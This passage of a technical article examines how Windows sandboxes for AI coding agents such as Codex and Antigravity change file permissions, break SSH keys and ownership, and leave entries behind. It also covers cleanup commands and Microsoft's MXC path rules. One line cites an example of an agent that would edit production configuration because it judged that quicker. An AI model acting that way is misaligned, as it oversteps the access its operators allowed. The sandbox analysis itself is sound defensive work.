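These access control entries name accounts that programs run under, and they give those accounts access to files they couldn't access before, so Wiesen's argument about the synthetic SID no longer applies. The write-restricted token doesn't limit this access either, because it restricts only writes.

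According to *Commit graph*, a single background process adds these entries for both accounts. It starts with the folder that holds Codex's command runner so that commands can run before the rest is finished. Until the process finishes, Codex needs its temporary junction because PowerShell can use a folder as its working folder only if it has access to every folder in the path. The junction is in the sandbox account's home folder, where the account can read the whole path.

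Copying a file is sometimes a better way to make it readable than adding permissions. The Codex desktop app is installed in a Windows folder from which the sandbox accounts can't run programs. *Commit graph* records that in March 2026 OpenAI began copying the two programs the accounts need into `.sandbox-bin`, a folder inside Codex's own settings folder. The accounts can run the copies but can't change them, and the permissions on the original folder stay the same. This approach would hardly be practical for a whole user profile.

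Codex itself depends on a private folder, which holds the sandbox accounts' passwords. Its setup program originally encrypted the passwords while running as an administrator, and Codex then couldn't decrypt them while running as the ordinary user. In January 2026, OpenAI switched to encryption that any account on the machine can undo. After that, only the file's permissions kept the passwords from the sandbox accounts, so OpenAI moved the file to a folder that those accounts can't read.

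### A private key that another account may read

In February 2026, a user opened a GitHub issue about the permissions that Codex had added. According to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*, the sandbox accounts had received read access to `C:\Users` and every folder below it, and some users found the accounts in the permissions of entire secondary drives. Wiesen's narrower list includes only the profile of the person who runs Codex. On a machine that Dana shares with Ben, a grant on all of `C:\Users` could expose Ben's files as well as Dana's.

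The clearest damage was to SSH. Suppose Dana's key is in `C:\Users\Dana\.ssh`, and Codex adds an inheritable read entry for its accounts to her profile folder:

| Question about the key | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Can Dana's programs read it? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the sandbox accounts read it? | No | Yes |
| Does OpenSSH accept it? | Yes | No |

Dana now runs `git push` in her own terminal, with no agent involved, and it fails. Windows would let OpenSSH read the key, but OpenSSH rejects it because of the extra entry in the key file's access control list.

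The evidence for this effect is strong. The effect follows from OpenSSH's rule about private keys, users reported it, and OpenAI changed its code in response.

OpenSSH's rejection of the key was also justified, because commands chosen by a language model could now read it, and a command with internet access could have sent it to someone else. Commands in the unelevated mode can read the key too, since they can read whatever Dana can. But the key's ACL doesn't change in that mode, so OpenSSH works normally and Dana gets no warning.

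### OpenAI's answer and its fixes

OpenAI first replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon. Users who objected could switch to the unelevated mode in Codex's settings file. Gadget Hacks reports that the reply was poorly received in the thread, where people had described broken programs and an agent that could read nearly everything.

Switching to the unelevated mode avoids the effects on other programs, because that mode needs no read entries. But the unelevated mode doesn't limit what the agent can read, and it lacks the firewall rule. Changing the setting also seems unlikely to remove entries that Codex has already added.

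OpenAI had a reasonable case for granting broad access, since it can't predict which tools a command will need, but it could have started with less. On 12 February, Codex gained a command that lets users give the sandbox access to a folder it can't read. With a narrower default, users would have needed that command more often, but fewer private files would have been exposed.

On 26 February, soon after the complaint, iceweasel-oai fixed the problem by stopping Codex from granting its accounts read access to `.ssh` and a few other folders. The commit message gives OpenSSH's check as the reason and links to issue 12226 as an example.

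The developer efrazer-oai describes two further changes, made in April, in *windows-sandbox-rs* (2026). The first ended grants on the profile folder itself, because an inheritable entry on `C:\Users\Dana` can apply to `.ssh` even if the setup program never touches `.ssh` directly. The February exclusion may therefore have failed on machines where the profile folder still received an entry.

The second change covers keys that users keep somewhere else. It works as follows:

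1. Codex reads `.ssh\config`, the user's SSH settings, and any further files that those settings include.
2. It collects the paths that the settings name for keys, certificates, lists of known servers and a few similar items.
3. It traces each path back to the folder directly inside the user's profile.
4. It removes those folders from the lists of places where it grants read or write access.

For example, if Dana's settings name the key `~/.keys/devbox`, Codex excludes all of `C:\Users\Dana\.keys`. The third step makes the rule rather coarse. If she kept the key at `~/code/keys/devbox`, Codex could exclude her whole `code` folder, and the agent might be unable to work on the projects in it. Keeping keys in a separate folder avoids this.

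These changes show that OpenAI had narrowed the read access, although Gadget Hacks found no confirmation of it. Wiesen's May 2026 account still lists the profile folder among the places that receive read permissions. The code changes are more specific and probably the better guide, so his list may describe the original design. Neither the February nor the April message mentions removing old entries, so a machine where Dana set up Codex in January may still have the SSH problem.

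### Vivaldi and Cricut Design Space

One user in the February thread blamed Codex for two other faults. Copy-protected video stopped working in the Vivaldi browser, and Design Space, the software for Cricut cutting machines, got access errors when starting child processes. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but both worked again after the user removed Codex's entries from the ACLs.

That last step is a fair test, and it makes a coincidence less likely. But this is one user's diagnosis, reported in a Gadget Hacks article with unreliable dates. The article puts the launch of the first Windows sandbox in March 2026, a month after the complaints about that sandbox.

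It is also hard to see how the entries could have caused these faults. Granting another account read access doesn't reduce the access Dana's programs have. Rewriting a folder's ACL can refresh outdated inherited entries below it, and a program might lose access that way, but removing Codex's entries wouldn't then have restored that access. Perhaps the two programs check the permissions on their own folders, as OpenSSH does with keys.

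*Antigravity breaks Discord and system permissions* similarly reports that the entries Google's Antigravity makes for AppContainers break the chat program Discord. Vivaldi and Discord both use browser code from Chromium, which runs its child processes in its own sandbox. A conflict with that sandbox is possible, but neither report establishes one.

### Files that belong to the sandbox account

Windows normally makes the account that creates a file its owner. In the unelevated mode that account is Dana's. In the elevated mode, ownership depends on how a command changes the project:

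| What the command does | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|
| Edits Dana's file in place | Dana |
| Creates a file or folder | The sandbox account |
| Writes a new version and puts it in place of Dana's file | The sandbox account |

Many editors and code formatters save files in the last of these ways, so the sandbox account can end up owning files that Dana wrote. The same may happen when Codex edits files with its own patch tool, which also runs under the sandbox account.

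On 9 April 2026, a Codex user reported that this had made part of a project uneditable. Codex had worked there before, but its edits now failed in the elevated sandbox. Restarting the computer and switching to another code editor didn't help. The same edit succeeded at once in Full Access mode.

The user found that the project's top folder still had the right owner, but `src`, `src\Core` and hundreds of other items belonged to CodexSandboxOffline. According to Codex's log, the setup program tried to add write entries for the sandbox group and the synthetic SID to `src\Core`, and Windows refused with error 5, "access denied".

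The user suspected that a lost internet connection or an update had interrupted the setup and corrupted the ownership. The ordinary rules are enough to explain it. Suppose Dana's project is in `D:\shop`, where Authenticated Users have Windows' standard Modify permission:

1. Dana created `D:\shop`, so she owns it and can change its ACL.
2. The agent creates `D:\shop\src`. The new folder inherits the Modify permission, but its owner is CodexSandboxOffline.
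3. Dana can still edit everything in `src`. She can't change the folder's ACL, because she doesn't own it and Modify doesn't include that right.
4. Codex later runs its setup again under Dana's account and tries to add an entry to `src`. Windows refuses.

This would also explain why Full Access mode worked, since an edit in that mode needs only Dana's write permission. Dana would probably never have this problem in her profile folder, because she has full control there and new folders inherit it. Full control includes the right to change a folder's ACL, regardless of who owns the folder. The explanation remains an inference because the user posted the folders' owners but not their ACLs.

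Another user had a related problem in August 2026. Codex could edit existing files in a `Docs` folder but couldn't create new ones, and the folder again belonged to CodexSandboxOffline. Codex's output attributed the failure to an extra ownership rule in its patch tool, but this was a guess. After someone pointed the user to the April report, the user wrote that it had solved the problem. The two cases make a link with ownership plausible, but their symptoms differ, and the evidence is weaker than for the SSH fault, which OpenAI confirmed with a fix.

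### Repairing the ownership

The April user first tried to change the owner from an ordinary terminal, and Windows refused. Three commands worked from a PowerShell window with administrator's rights. For Dana's project on a computer named PC, they would be:

`takeown /F "D:\shop" /R /D Y`

`icacls "D:\shop" /setowner "PC\Dana" /T /C`

`icacls "D:\shop" /inheritance:e /T /C`

The first command forcibly takes ownership of the whole tree. The second makes Dana the owner, which matters if she ran the first from a separate administrator account. The order matters because `icacls` can't force a change of ownership by itself.

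The third command turns on inheritance for every file and folder. It is riskier because it also affects folders that someone deliberately protected, such as one that holds keys. Dana should try Codex again after the second command, and use the third only on the folders that still fail.

The repair doesn't last, since the next folder that the agent creates will belong to the sandbox account again. Dana can prevent the setup error by giving herself full control of the project:

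`icacls "D:\shop" /grant "PC\Dana:(OI)(CI)F"`

New folders then inherit an entry that lets her change their ACLs, even if she doesn't own the folders. She has to run this command before the agent starts work or after the repair, because it can fail on folders that the sandbox account already owns. A sandbox's setup program could add the same entry for the user when it prepares the workspace.

### Git's ownership check

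Git's ownership check can fail for the same reason. Since 2022, Git has refused to work in a repository that belongs to another user, because the repository's settings and hooks can start programs. It checks who owns the top folder and `.git`, but not other subfolders. In the April case, the top folder still belonged to the user, and the report mentions no Git errors.

Git's ownership check can cause trouble in both directions when an agent has its own account. If Git runs as CodexSandboxOffline in a repository that belongs to Dana, even `git log` would fail by default. The tool has to mark the folder as safe with Git's `safe.directory` setting. It can pass this setting in the command's environment, so that the exception applies only to that command and Dana's Git settings stay the same.

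In the opposite case, the agent creates the repository, for instance with `git clone`. The repository then belongs to the sandbox account, and Git reports "dubious ownership" when Dana tries to use it from her own terminal. She could stop the error by making herself the owner or adding the folder to `safe.directory`. Before doing either, she should check `.git\config` and `.git\hooks`, because the agent could write to both when it created the repository, and Git will run any commands they contain with her rights.

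## Removing the permissions afterwards

When a coding agent exits, the entries added for it stay in the ACLs of the user's files until a program or a person removes them. Some tools leave them there so that the next session can start sooner. Others remove them after each run, which takes longer and can fail if the tool crashes.

### Leaving the grant in place or removing it each time

Codex leaves its grant in place. Wiesen describes a setup step that creates the synthetic SID only if it doesn't already exist, and he mentions no step that removes permissions when a session ends. Sandy adds ACL entries for each run and deletes them when the run ends. MXC does the same when it has to fall back on editing ACLs.

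Removing the permissions after each run takes much more work than leaving them in place. For the project with 220,001 items, a tool that cleans up needs one pass to add its entry and another to remove it, or 440,002 visits per run. Ten runs take about 4.4 million visits, while a lasting grant takes 220,001 in total. If each visit takes a tenth of a millisecond, which is only a guess, the totals are over seven minutes and 22 seconds respectively. The delay would make large projects impractical for a tool that treats every command as a separate run.

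How much safety Dana gains by removing an entry depends on the identity it names. Between sessions, no process normally has Codex's synthetic SID in its restricted list, so an entry for that SID gives nobody access. An entry for a sandbox account remains usable by any program that logs on as that account. Gemini CLI's low integrity labels also outlast the session, and they leave the folder open to every low-integrity process until they are removed. Even an entry that nobody can use may make OpenSSH reject a key, and the entry can stay on a file that Dana moves out of the workspace.

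A tool that cleans up also has to choose between using one SID repeatedly and creating a new one for each run:

| | Same SID every time | New SID for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Entry left behind after a crash | Later runs can use it | Later runs can't use it |
| Growth of the ACL | None after the first run | One more entry for each failed cleanup |
| Two agents in one folder | Removing the entry for one also cuts off the other | Each has its own entry |

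Sandy creates a new SID for each run, but in MXC the SID depends on the container's name. Holmwood notes that the same name gives the same SID across runs. Suppose Dana uses a container called `agent` in `C:\shop`, and a crash leaves its access control entry on the folder. If she then uses the same name for `C:\blog`, commands from the blog project can write to `C:\shop` until MXC removes the entry. Using a different container name for each project prevents this.

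Removing an entry doesn't stop a process from using a file it already has open, so before editing the ACLs, a tool should end every process it started. It should also remove the allow entry on the workspace before the deny entry on `.git`, because in the opposite order `.git` would be writable for a moment.

### Restoring the old list or deleting the sandbox's entries

The simplest way to undo a change is to save the folder's ACL beforehand and write the saved copy back at the end. This works only if nobody else changes the ACL in between. A safer method is to read the current ACL at the end and delete only the entries for the sandbox's SID.

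Suppose two agents, A and B, work in `C:\proj` with different SIDs. Agent A exits first. In the meantime, Dana gives her colleague Ben access to the folder.

| Time | Event | ACL if the agents restore saved copies | ACL if they delete their own entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A saves the list and adds its entry | Dana, A | Dana, A |
| 9:10 | B saves the list and adds its entry | Dana, A, B | Dana, A, B |
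| 9:20 | Dana adds Ben | Dana, A, B, Ben | Dana, A, B, Ben |
| 9:30 | A exits | Dana | Dana, B, Ben |
| 9:50 | B exits | Dana, A | Dana, Ben |

With saved copies, B can no longer open files for writing after 9:30, although it is still working, and Ben loses the access that Dana gave him ten minutes earlier. Restoring B's copy at 9:50 brings back the entry for A, which stays because A has already exited and will not check again.

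A saved copy of a folder's access control list also has to include the folder's inheritance setting, which isn't one of the list's entries. If a tool restores the entries without that setting, inherited entries can become explicit ones, and the folder then stops inheriting changes to its parent's permissions.

Sandy uses deletion. For each item it granted access to, it searches the ACL for the run's SID and removes only the matching entries. This is the better method, but it requires each run to have its own SID. If runs A and B shared one, A's cleanup at 9:30 would also remove B's permission.

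Codex sessions can share SIDs. Two sessions in the same project use the same entry, and sessions in different projects share the generic SID's entry on the temporary folder. To delete these entries at the end of each session, Codex would first have to check that no other session needed them, and leaving them in place avoids that check.

Deleting entries may not reverse everything a sandbox did to a folder. If a tool turned off inheritance on a subfolder, inheritance stays off after the sandbox's entry is gone. Files created by a sandbox account still belong to that account. If an entry for the same SID existed before the run, deleting it removes a permission that the run didn't add. To undo such changes, a tool needs a record of the folder's state before the run.

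### When the process is killed

Cleanup code normally runs inside the tool itself, so it doesn't run if the tool stops abruptly. On a normal exit, Sandy deletes its permission entries, its temporary AppContainer profile, the firewall rules tied to that profile, and its registry records of the run. It does none of this if the power fails or someone ends the program with `taskkill /f`.

Holmwood found that MXC reverses its changes immediately when its own code fails with an internal error or the user presses Ctrl-C. To recover from more abrupt stops, MXC saves a state file to disk for each entry it adds. At its next start, it uses these files to find and remove entries left behind by an earlier run.

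A tool should save the record before it adds the entry, and delete the record only after it has removed the entry. A crash can then leave a record of an entry that doesn't exist, which is harmless. If the tool added the entry first, a crash before it saved the record would leave an entry with no record.

The next start may never come. If MXC crashes and Dana then switches to another tool, its entries stay on her files. Sandy covers this case better. Each run registers a scheduled task that starts Sandy's cleanup the next time the user logs on, and Sandy deletes the task after a normal exit. Dana can also run the cleanup herself:

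`sandy.exe --cleanup`

The command removes permission entries, scheduled tasks and temporary AppContainer profiles that crashed runs left behind. It doesn't affect active runs or profiles the user saved for later use. Sandy also checks for leftovers whenever it starts, and reports what it recovered and what still needs attention. But if Dana deletes `sandy.exe` right after a crash, the scheduled task has no program to start.

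Moving or renaming a folder can defeat this kind of recovery. Suppose a tool records the path `C:\proj`, the power fails, and Dana renames the folder to `C:\proj-old` before she starts the tool again. The entry is still on the folder, but the recorded path no longer exists. The tool also can't find the folder if the project is on an external drive that isn't plugged in. A well-designed tool would keep the record and try again later.

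Codex keeps records of its deny-read entries, sorted by SID, and can use them to find entries that no current rule requires. A lasting deny entry needs a record more than a lasting allow entry does, because it can break a later session. If Dana's rules block `.env` files on Monday and she drops the rule on Tuesday, Monday's entries would still stop the agent from reading those files. The records don't help remove the write grants, which stay on the workspace.

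Anthropic's sandbox-runtime has a state database and an uninstall command. Dana should run the command before she deletes the package, since a later cleanup may depend on the database.

According to Microsoft's MXC documentation of October 2026, on versions of Windows without the newer built-in mechanism, MXC blocks denied paths by putting deny entries on the files for the length of the run. A crash can therefore leave deny entries behind too. If such an entry names a container's SID, it doesn't affect Dana's own programs, but a later container of the same name might fail to open the file.

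A tool can also avoid editing ACLs. One of MXC's other methods keeps its path rules in a Windows component, and a single command clears them. A sample configuration for Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, sets `allowDaclMutation: false`, which turns off the ACL method. This leaves no ACL changes to undo, but the sandbox presumably can't run on a machine that offers no other method.

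### Orphaned SIDs

Windows stores permissions with each file and keeps no index of which files contain entries for a particular SID, so when someone deletes an account, its entries stay behind. Permission editors can't translate the orphaned SID into a name, so they show the raw SID or "Account Unknown".

Windows doesn't reuse the SID of a deleted ordinary account. If Dana deletes `CodexSandboxOffline` and a new installation creates an account with the same name, Windows gives the new account a different SID. The old entries don't apply to it, so the setup has to add new entries alongside the old ones.

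Windows calculates an AppContainer's SID from the container's name. If a tool deletes the profile and later creates another with the same name, the new container will have the same SID and can use every access control entry left over from the old one.

Codex's synthetic SIDs never had an account, so they look orphaned even while Codex is using them. The SID of a colleague's company account may also fail to translate to a name while Dana's laptop is away from the company network. A failed name lookup is therefore weak evidence that an entry is left over. Codex stops using a synthetic SID once it no longer has a record of it, for instance after someone deletes the `cap_sid` file.

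Tools that create an account for each run could produce orphaned SIDs quickly. MXC's experimental isolation sessions, for example, create a new agent account and delete it at the end. The calls Holmwood lists include no separate step for removing the account's access to the user's folders. Unless the Windows component that deletes the account also removes its access control entries, every run would leave an orphaned SID on each shared folder.

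### What users found after uninstalling Codex

Users in the GitHub thread of February 2026 reported that uninstalling Codex left access control entries for its SIDs throughout their file systems. This account is second-hand, from Gadget Hacks, which found no confirmation by May that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

The report is plausible because removing every entry would take a lot of work. Codex can have entries on every workspace and writable root the user ever opened, on the profile and system folders that its accounts need to read, and on any world-writable folders it found. An uninstaller would need a list of all these places and would have to go through each tree. A May 2026 copy of OpenAI's Windows documentation has troubleshooting steps for failed setups, logon errors and folders open to Everyone, but it doesn't explain how to remove Codex's entries.

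Leftover entries for deleted accounts give nobody access. But if an uninstaller leaves the accounts in place, their entries still work, and the accounts can still read what Codex let them read. Dana can run `Get-LocalUser CodexSandbox*` in PowerShell to check whether the accounts still exist.

### Antigravity and the failing Electron programs

Users of Google's Antigravity blame leftover entries for a more serious problem. Both main reports concern programs, including Discord, built with Electron, a framework that packages a desktop application with Chromium's browser code.

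In *Antigravity breaks Discord and system permissions*, a user who had just reformatted a computer reports that Discord crashed on startup. The user traced the crash to an AppContainer entry that Antigravity had added to `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Programs`, where many programs install themselves for a single user. The user says the entry kept Electron programs from starting the sandbox for their graphics process. For another user, Discord and Termius, a remote-login program, stopped working, but Visual Studio Code still worked.

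*[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables* describes a slower decline under Antigravity 2.0.4 on Windows 11. Unresolvable SIDs pile up in the ACLs over many sessions. Eventually the agent can't run even an `echo` command, and then Discord and Antigravity itself freeze or fail to start. Deleting the entries helps until new ones accumulate, so the user wrote a script to delete them.

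The users have fairly good evidence that the fault is connected with permissions, since more than one of them repaired it by editing ACLs. Their explanation is harder to accept. Allow entries for deleted containers match no token, so Windows skips them, and they can't take access away from Discord however many there are.

The install locations don't fit well either. Discord normally installs in `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Discord`, which is outside the `Programs` folder and inherits no permissions from it. Visual Studio Code's single-user installer does put it in `Programs`, yet it was the program that kept working.

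A missing ACL entry is a more likely cause of the failures than an extra one. If a tool replaces a folder's ACL instead of adding its own entry, programs that relied on the lost entries can no longer access the folder. The loss could affect only part of a program. Discord's main process runs with the user's ordinary token, but its graphics process runs in a sandbox with fewer rights and may depend on an entry that the main process doesn't need. The first user implies that the programs start when run with `--disable-gpu-sandbox`, which would fit this explanation.

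Deleting the orphaned entries could then help through a side effect. A user in the earlier thread posted a PowerShell script that removes AppContainer entries from three folders and writes each changed ACL back. Writing a folder's ACL makes Windows refresh the inherited entries on everything below it, which could restore a missing entry further down. Because the script both removes entries and triggers this refresh, its success doesn't show which of the two fixed the problem.

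Two experiments could show which explanation is right. On an affected machine, someone could make a harmless change to the folder's ACL without removing the orphaned entries. If Discord then starts, the refresh fixed the problem. On a healthy machine, someone could add an allow entry for an unused AppContainer SID. If Discord then crashes, the users were right that the entry is the cause. Some part of the program must then be reading the ACL itself, as OpenSSH does with keys.

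The agent's broken terminal may have a separate cause. Two people who replied to the later report got the error "opening NUL for ACL write: Access is denied". Antigravity seems to have been trying to add an entry to the NUL device's ACL, as Codex does. Writing data to NUL and changing its ACL require separate rights, so when one of the two users wrote to NUL with an ordinary command and concluded that the device was fine, the test did not cover the operation that had failed. This user got the terminal working again after resetting permissions, deleting Antigravity's data and reinstalling the program, so it is unclear which change fixed it.

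### How many entries fit in one list

Orphaned entries could also fill the ACL. An ACL stores its size in a 16-bit number, so it can't exceed 65,535 bytes, or about 64 KB. The header takes 8 bytes, which leaves 65,527 for entries.

An ordinary entry takes 8 bytes for its type, flags, size and access mask, plus the length of the SID. A SID takes 8 bytes, plus 4 for each number after the first two in its written form. The SID of a local account, such as `S-1-5-21-111-222-333-1005`, has five of these additional numbers, and the package SID of an AppContainer has eight.

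| Entry for | SID | Whole entry | Most that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local account | 28 bytes | 36 bytes | 1,820 |
| An AppContainer | 40 bytes | 48 bytes | 1,365 |

The folder's normal entries take up some of this space, so the real number is slightly lower. If a tool left one AppContainer entry on a folder per session, and Dana had five sessions a day, the list would fill up in about nine months. If it left one per command, at a hundred commands a day, the list would fill up in two weeks.

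When the list is full, Windows can't add another entry, but the existing ones keep working. A full list could explain why an agent suddenly can't run anything and then recovers once the user clears the old entries. It doesn't explain why Discord crashes, and it can't explain the report from the newly formatted computer, where the user blamed a single entry. Neither user says how many entries a folder had, and a count of only a few dozen would rule out the size limit.

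### Finding and removing the entries safely

The PowerShell script from the Antigravity thread shows some of the risks of cleaning up by hand. It removes every explicit entry on its three folders whose SID starts with `S-1-15-2-` and has no readable name, whichever program added it, so an AppContainer still in use could lose its access. The script makes no backup and deletes entries without confirmation. It also checks only `%LOCALAPPDATA%`, `%APPDATA%` and `C:\Program Files` themselves, so it would miss an entry set directly on `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Programs`, the folder the first user blamed.

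Dana should search for the SIDs of one particular tool instead. For Codex, the synthetic SIDs are in the `cap_sid` file in her profile's `.codex` folder. Two PowerShell commands list the SIDs of the accounts and of any group that Codex created for them:

`Get-LocalUser CodexSandbox* | Select-Object Name, SID`

`Get-LocalGroup Codex* | Select-Object Name, SID`

She should write these down before she uninstalls anything, because afterwards she may have only unexplained numbers to go by. If the tool has its own cleanup or uninstall command, she should use that first. She then closes the agent and saves the current permissions of the project from an administrator's command prompt:

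`icacls "C:\proj" /save "%USERPROFILE%\proj-acl.txt" /T /C`

The saved file is for emergencies only, since restoring it would also undo any later changes. The next command lists the items in the project whose ACLs name a given SID:

`icacls "C:\proj" /findsid "*S-1-5-21-111-222-333-1005" /T /C`

Running `icacls` on one of these items without further options shows its entries, with the mark `(I)` on the inherited ones. Dana can't usefully delete an inherited entry where it appears. She has to remove the original from the folder above, and Windows then updates everything below. For a grant on the project's top folder, the command is:

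`icacls "C:\proj" /remove:g "*S-1-5-21-111-222-333-1005"`

Afterwards she repeats the search. If it still finds allow entries, someone set them directly on items further down, and she can run the same command on those items. She removes the deny entries last:

`icacls "C:\proj" /remove:d "*S-1-5-21-111-222-333-1005" /T /C`

She repeats this for each SID and for each place where the tool had permissions, including other drives. Using `icacls /reset` instead would also remove permissions that Dana set herself, because it replaces all the explicit permissions on an item with inherited ones. If she also wants to delete the sandbox accounts, she should first take ownership of any files they own and check that the searches find nothing more.

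## Path rules held by Windows rather than on the files

OpenAI explained in May 2026 that it had built its own sandbox because Windows had no counterpart to Seatbelt or bubblewrap. That explanation was soon out of date, because on 26 May Microsoft published documentation for a Windows function that starts a program with a list of the folders it may write to. A week later, Microsoft (2026) introduced MXC, a sandbox project that uses that function.

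Windows can hold path rules itself, without storing them on the files. Each rule still belongs to an identity, the AppContainer in which the command runs, whereas on macOS it belongs directly to a process. The difference is small if every run has its own AppContainer.

### Three ways to apply the same lists

A tool that uses MXC declares the folders a command needs, for example:

`filesystem: { readwritePaths: ["C:\\proj"], readonlyPaths: ["C:\\Python"] }`

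MXC's default method on Windows, the process container, runs the command in an AppContainer. Since an AppContainer has little access by default, MXC has to open these two folders to it. Holmwood found in the source code of June 2026 that MXC tried three mechanisms in order:

1. If the system library `processmodel.dll` contains the function `Experimental_CreateProcessInSandbox`, MXC passes the lists to that function and Windows applies them.
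2. Otherwise, if Windows has the program `bfscfg.exe`, MXC uses it to register the paths with the Brokered File System (BFS). This Windows component mediates an AppContainer's access to files.
3. Otherwise, MXC adds entries for the AppContainer's package SID to the ACLs of the user's files.

Most users didn't have the second mechanism, because a developer had to switch it on when compiling MXC, and the standard build left it off. That build didn't look for `bfscfg.exe`, so on a machine without the new function it went straight to editing ACLs. In June this probably meant most machines, because Microsoft had promised the new process isolation first to Windows Insiders, who test preview versions.

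### One grant and its removal

Suppose Dana's tool runs a command in a container named `agent` and lets it write to `C:\proj`, the project with 220,001 items. With BFS, MXC makes the grant by running one command:

`bfscfg.exe --addpolicy --policybroker --filename C:\proj --appid agent --containerinherit`

The last option extends the rule to everything below the folder. For a read-only folder, MXC replaces `--policybroker` with `--policybrokerreadonly`. The BFS rule and the ACL entry then compare as follows:

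| Stage | BFS rule | ACL entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command starts | BFS stores one rule for the container | MXC adds an entry to the top folder, and Windows copies it to 220,000 items |
| The command opens `notes.txt` | BFS applies the rule for `C:\proj` | Windows finds the entry in the file's own ACL |
| After the command | `--clearpolicy` removes the container's rules | MXC removes the entry, and Windows updates the 220,000 items again |
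| If MXC stops before cleaning up | The rule may stay in BFS | The entry stays on the files until a later cleanup |

Holmwood argues that BFS leaves nothing to undo because it never changes the files' permissions. This is true of the files, but MXC has to run a command to clear the rules, which suggests that they can outlast the process they were meant for. A leftover rule, like a leftover ACL entry, would matter only if another container with the same name started later.

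A rule about a path also avoids several problems with inheritance. If BFS checks a file's current path, the agent immediately loses access to a file that Dana moves from `C:\proj` to her documents, and gains access to a file she moves in without another pass over the tree. OpenSSH accepts a key in the workspace because the rule adds no unexpected entry to the key's access control list.

Unlike an ACL grant, a path rule for `C:\proj` would presumably also cover folders that Dana deliberately protected from inheritance, such as `C:\proj\keys`. She therefore needs some other way to keep the agent out of them.

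### What the new function does with the lists

Microsoft's reference page *Create Process in Sandbox*, as it stood in June, describes two lists of folders, one for reading and writing and one for reading only. Windows applies each grant to all files and subfolders below the path. The lists require an AppContainer, and if a tool supplies paths without turning one on, the call fails instead of starting the command unprotected.

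Writable drive roots are an exception. If a tool lists `C:\` as writable, the command gets access to the root folder but not to the rest of the drive. This default is safer than the one in MXC's isolation sessions, where Microsoft needed an emergency filter to stop such grants from spreading. The page mentions the exception only for writable paths, so a tool maker should test how much of the drive a read-only grant on `C:\` opens.

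The tool also has to give the sandbox a name, which becomes the name of its AppContainer. Two sandboxes with the same name share file permissions, so here too each project needs its own name. Windows normally rejects a name that belongs to an installed application package, because the sandbox could otherwise receive permissions meant for that application.

This function most likely does not change the ACLs on Dana's files. Holmwood writes that Windows builds "the filesystem ACLs" from the lists, but Microsoft says that Windows grants the access through BFS policies. Microsoft is the better authority, since Holmwood was reading MXC's code, not the code of Windows itself. Microsoft expands BFS as "Bound File System" here, but it is almost certainly the same component, so the first two mechanisms both rest on it.

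Dana can check this by running `icacls "C:\proj"` before a sandboxed command starts and again while it is running. If the second output shows a new entry, something has edited the ACL.

### Blocking a folder inside the workspace

Dana's SSH keys in her profile need no rule, because an AppContainer normally can't read a private folder unless someone has granted it access. A path needs to be denied only if it is inside a folder that the agent may use, as `C:\proj\secrets` is.

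The function documented in June had no field for denied paths. A tool could try to deny one subfolder by leaving `C:\proj` off the list and naming the other subfolders individually, such as `C:\proj\src` and `C:\proj\tests`. But the agent then couldn't edit `package.json` at the top of the project or create a new folder beside `src`, which would be too restrictive for many projects.

MXC's preview didn't support denied paths on Windows either. By October Microsoft had added at least some support, which uses temporary deny entries on versions of Windows that lack the newer built-in mechanism. This implies that newer versions can block a path without changing its ACL.

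It is less clear whether the deny entries work. In the June code, the ACL method could already write deny entries, and it applied every entry to the AppContainer's SID. If Windows ignores deny entries for such a SID, as Sandy's developers believe, the folder is open unless Microsoft has since found another identity to deny or another way to block the path. A user could test this on a particular machine by putting a harmless file in a denied folder and having a sandboxed command try to read it and then change it.

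### MXC 1.0

Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026, with development kits for Rust, .NET and Node.js. Its process container is supported from Windows 11 24H2 (build 26100) onward, according to CodeReport Global, which cites Microsoft's support table. MXC may run on earlier builds, but Microsoft does not guarantee how it behaves there.

Build 26100 was also the minimum for the preview, and having that build doesn't guarantee that a machine has the new function. The June code checked for the function itself instead of the Windows version, and the October documentation still allowed for machines without it. A user running MXC 1.0 on Windows 11 therefore can't assume that the files' ACLs stay unchanged.

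CodeReport Global treats the development kit's `getPlatformSupport` check as only a first test, since it doesn't establish that every file rule will work. A tool maker can also forbid ACL changes in the configuration, as Crabbox's sample does.

Microsoft's attitude to the product has changed since June, though perhaps less than one would expect from the version number. In the preview's README, Microsoft warned that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft undertakes to defend anything it calls a security boundary, so it normally treats a way through one as a vulnerability to fix.

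The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, instead uses the phrase "managed execution boundary". Its example is an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's repository and read the production server's configuration, but the container should block it from editing that configuration, even if the agent decides that would be quicker. The agent can't change the policy, so it can't give itself write access.

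That is a stronger promise than came with the preview, but it isn't the commitment that "security boundary" implies. General availability doesn't imply that commitment either, and CodeReport Global warns against treating the release as a security certification. Developers who depend on it should look for an explicit statement in the documentation for the version they install.

### Codex's "mxc" setting

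OpenAI began connecting Codex to MXC in September 2026. According to Navigara, iceweasel-oai added three changes within ten days:

- On 13 September, Codex gained the code to run commands through MXC.
- On 17 September, it began to accept the setting `windows.sandbox = "mxc"`, which covers both commands and edits made with Codex's patch tool.
- On 22 September, it gained a second option, `features.prefer_mxc`, which is off by default.

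On a machine that can't run MXC natively, a command fails if `windows.sandbox = "mxc"` is set. With `features.prefer_mxc`, Codex uses MXC if Windows supports it and the network settings allow it, and otherwise keeps the sandbox the user configured. Codex makes this choice when it loads its settings. If a command later fails under MXC, Codex doesn't retry it under another sandbox.

The strict behaviour is sensible. Suppose Dana chose MXC because Codex's elevated mode had broken her SSH key. If Codex silently returned to that mode after an error, its setup program could edit the permissions she was trying to protect.

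With `mxc`, Codex also skips the prompts for its older setup, so a new MXC user should not end up with the sandbox accounts or their read entries. Files that the agent creates should also belong to Dana, because an AppContainer normally runs under the user's own account. Entries from an earlier Codex installation may remain, since there is no mention of removing them in the September changes.

Administrators can use a Codex requirement called `allowed_sandbox_implementations` to restrict the choice between the elevated and unelevated modes. It doesn't restrict MXC, so allowing only the elevated mode doesn't rule out `mxc`.

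In OpenAI's 18 November account, which covers Windows, macOS and Linux, Bolin says the aim is to let Codex work in the user's existing environment. That is hard to do with a sandbox based on AppContainer.

### Which method suits a coding agent

The methods differ more in what they do to the machine than in the rule that Dana would write. The table compares Codex's two older modes with the two ways in which MXC can open a folder:

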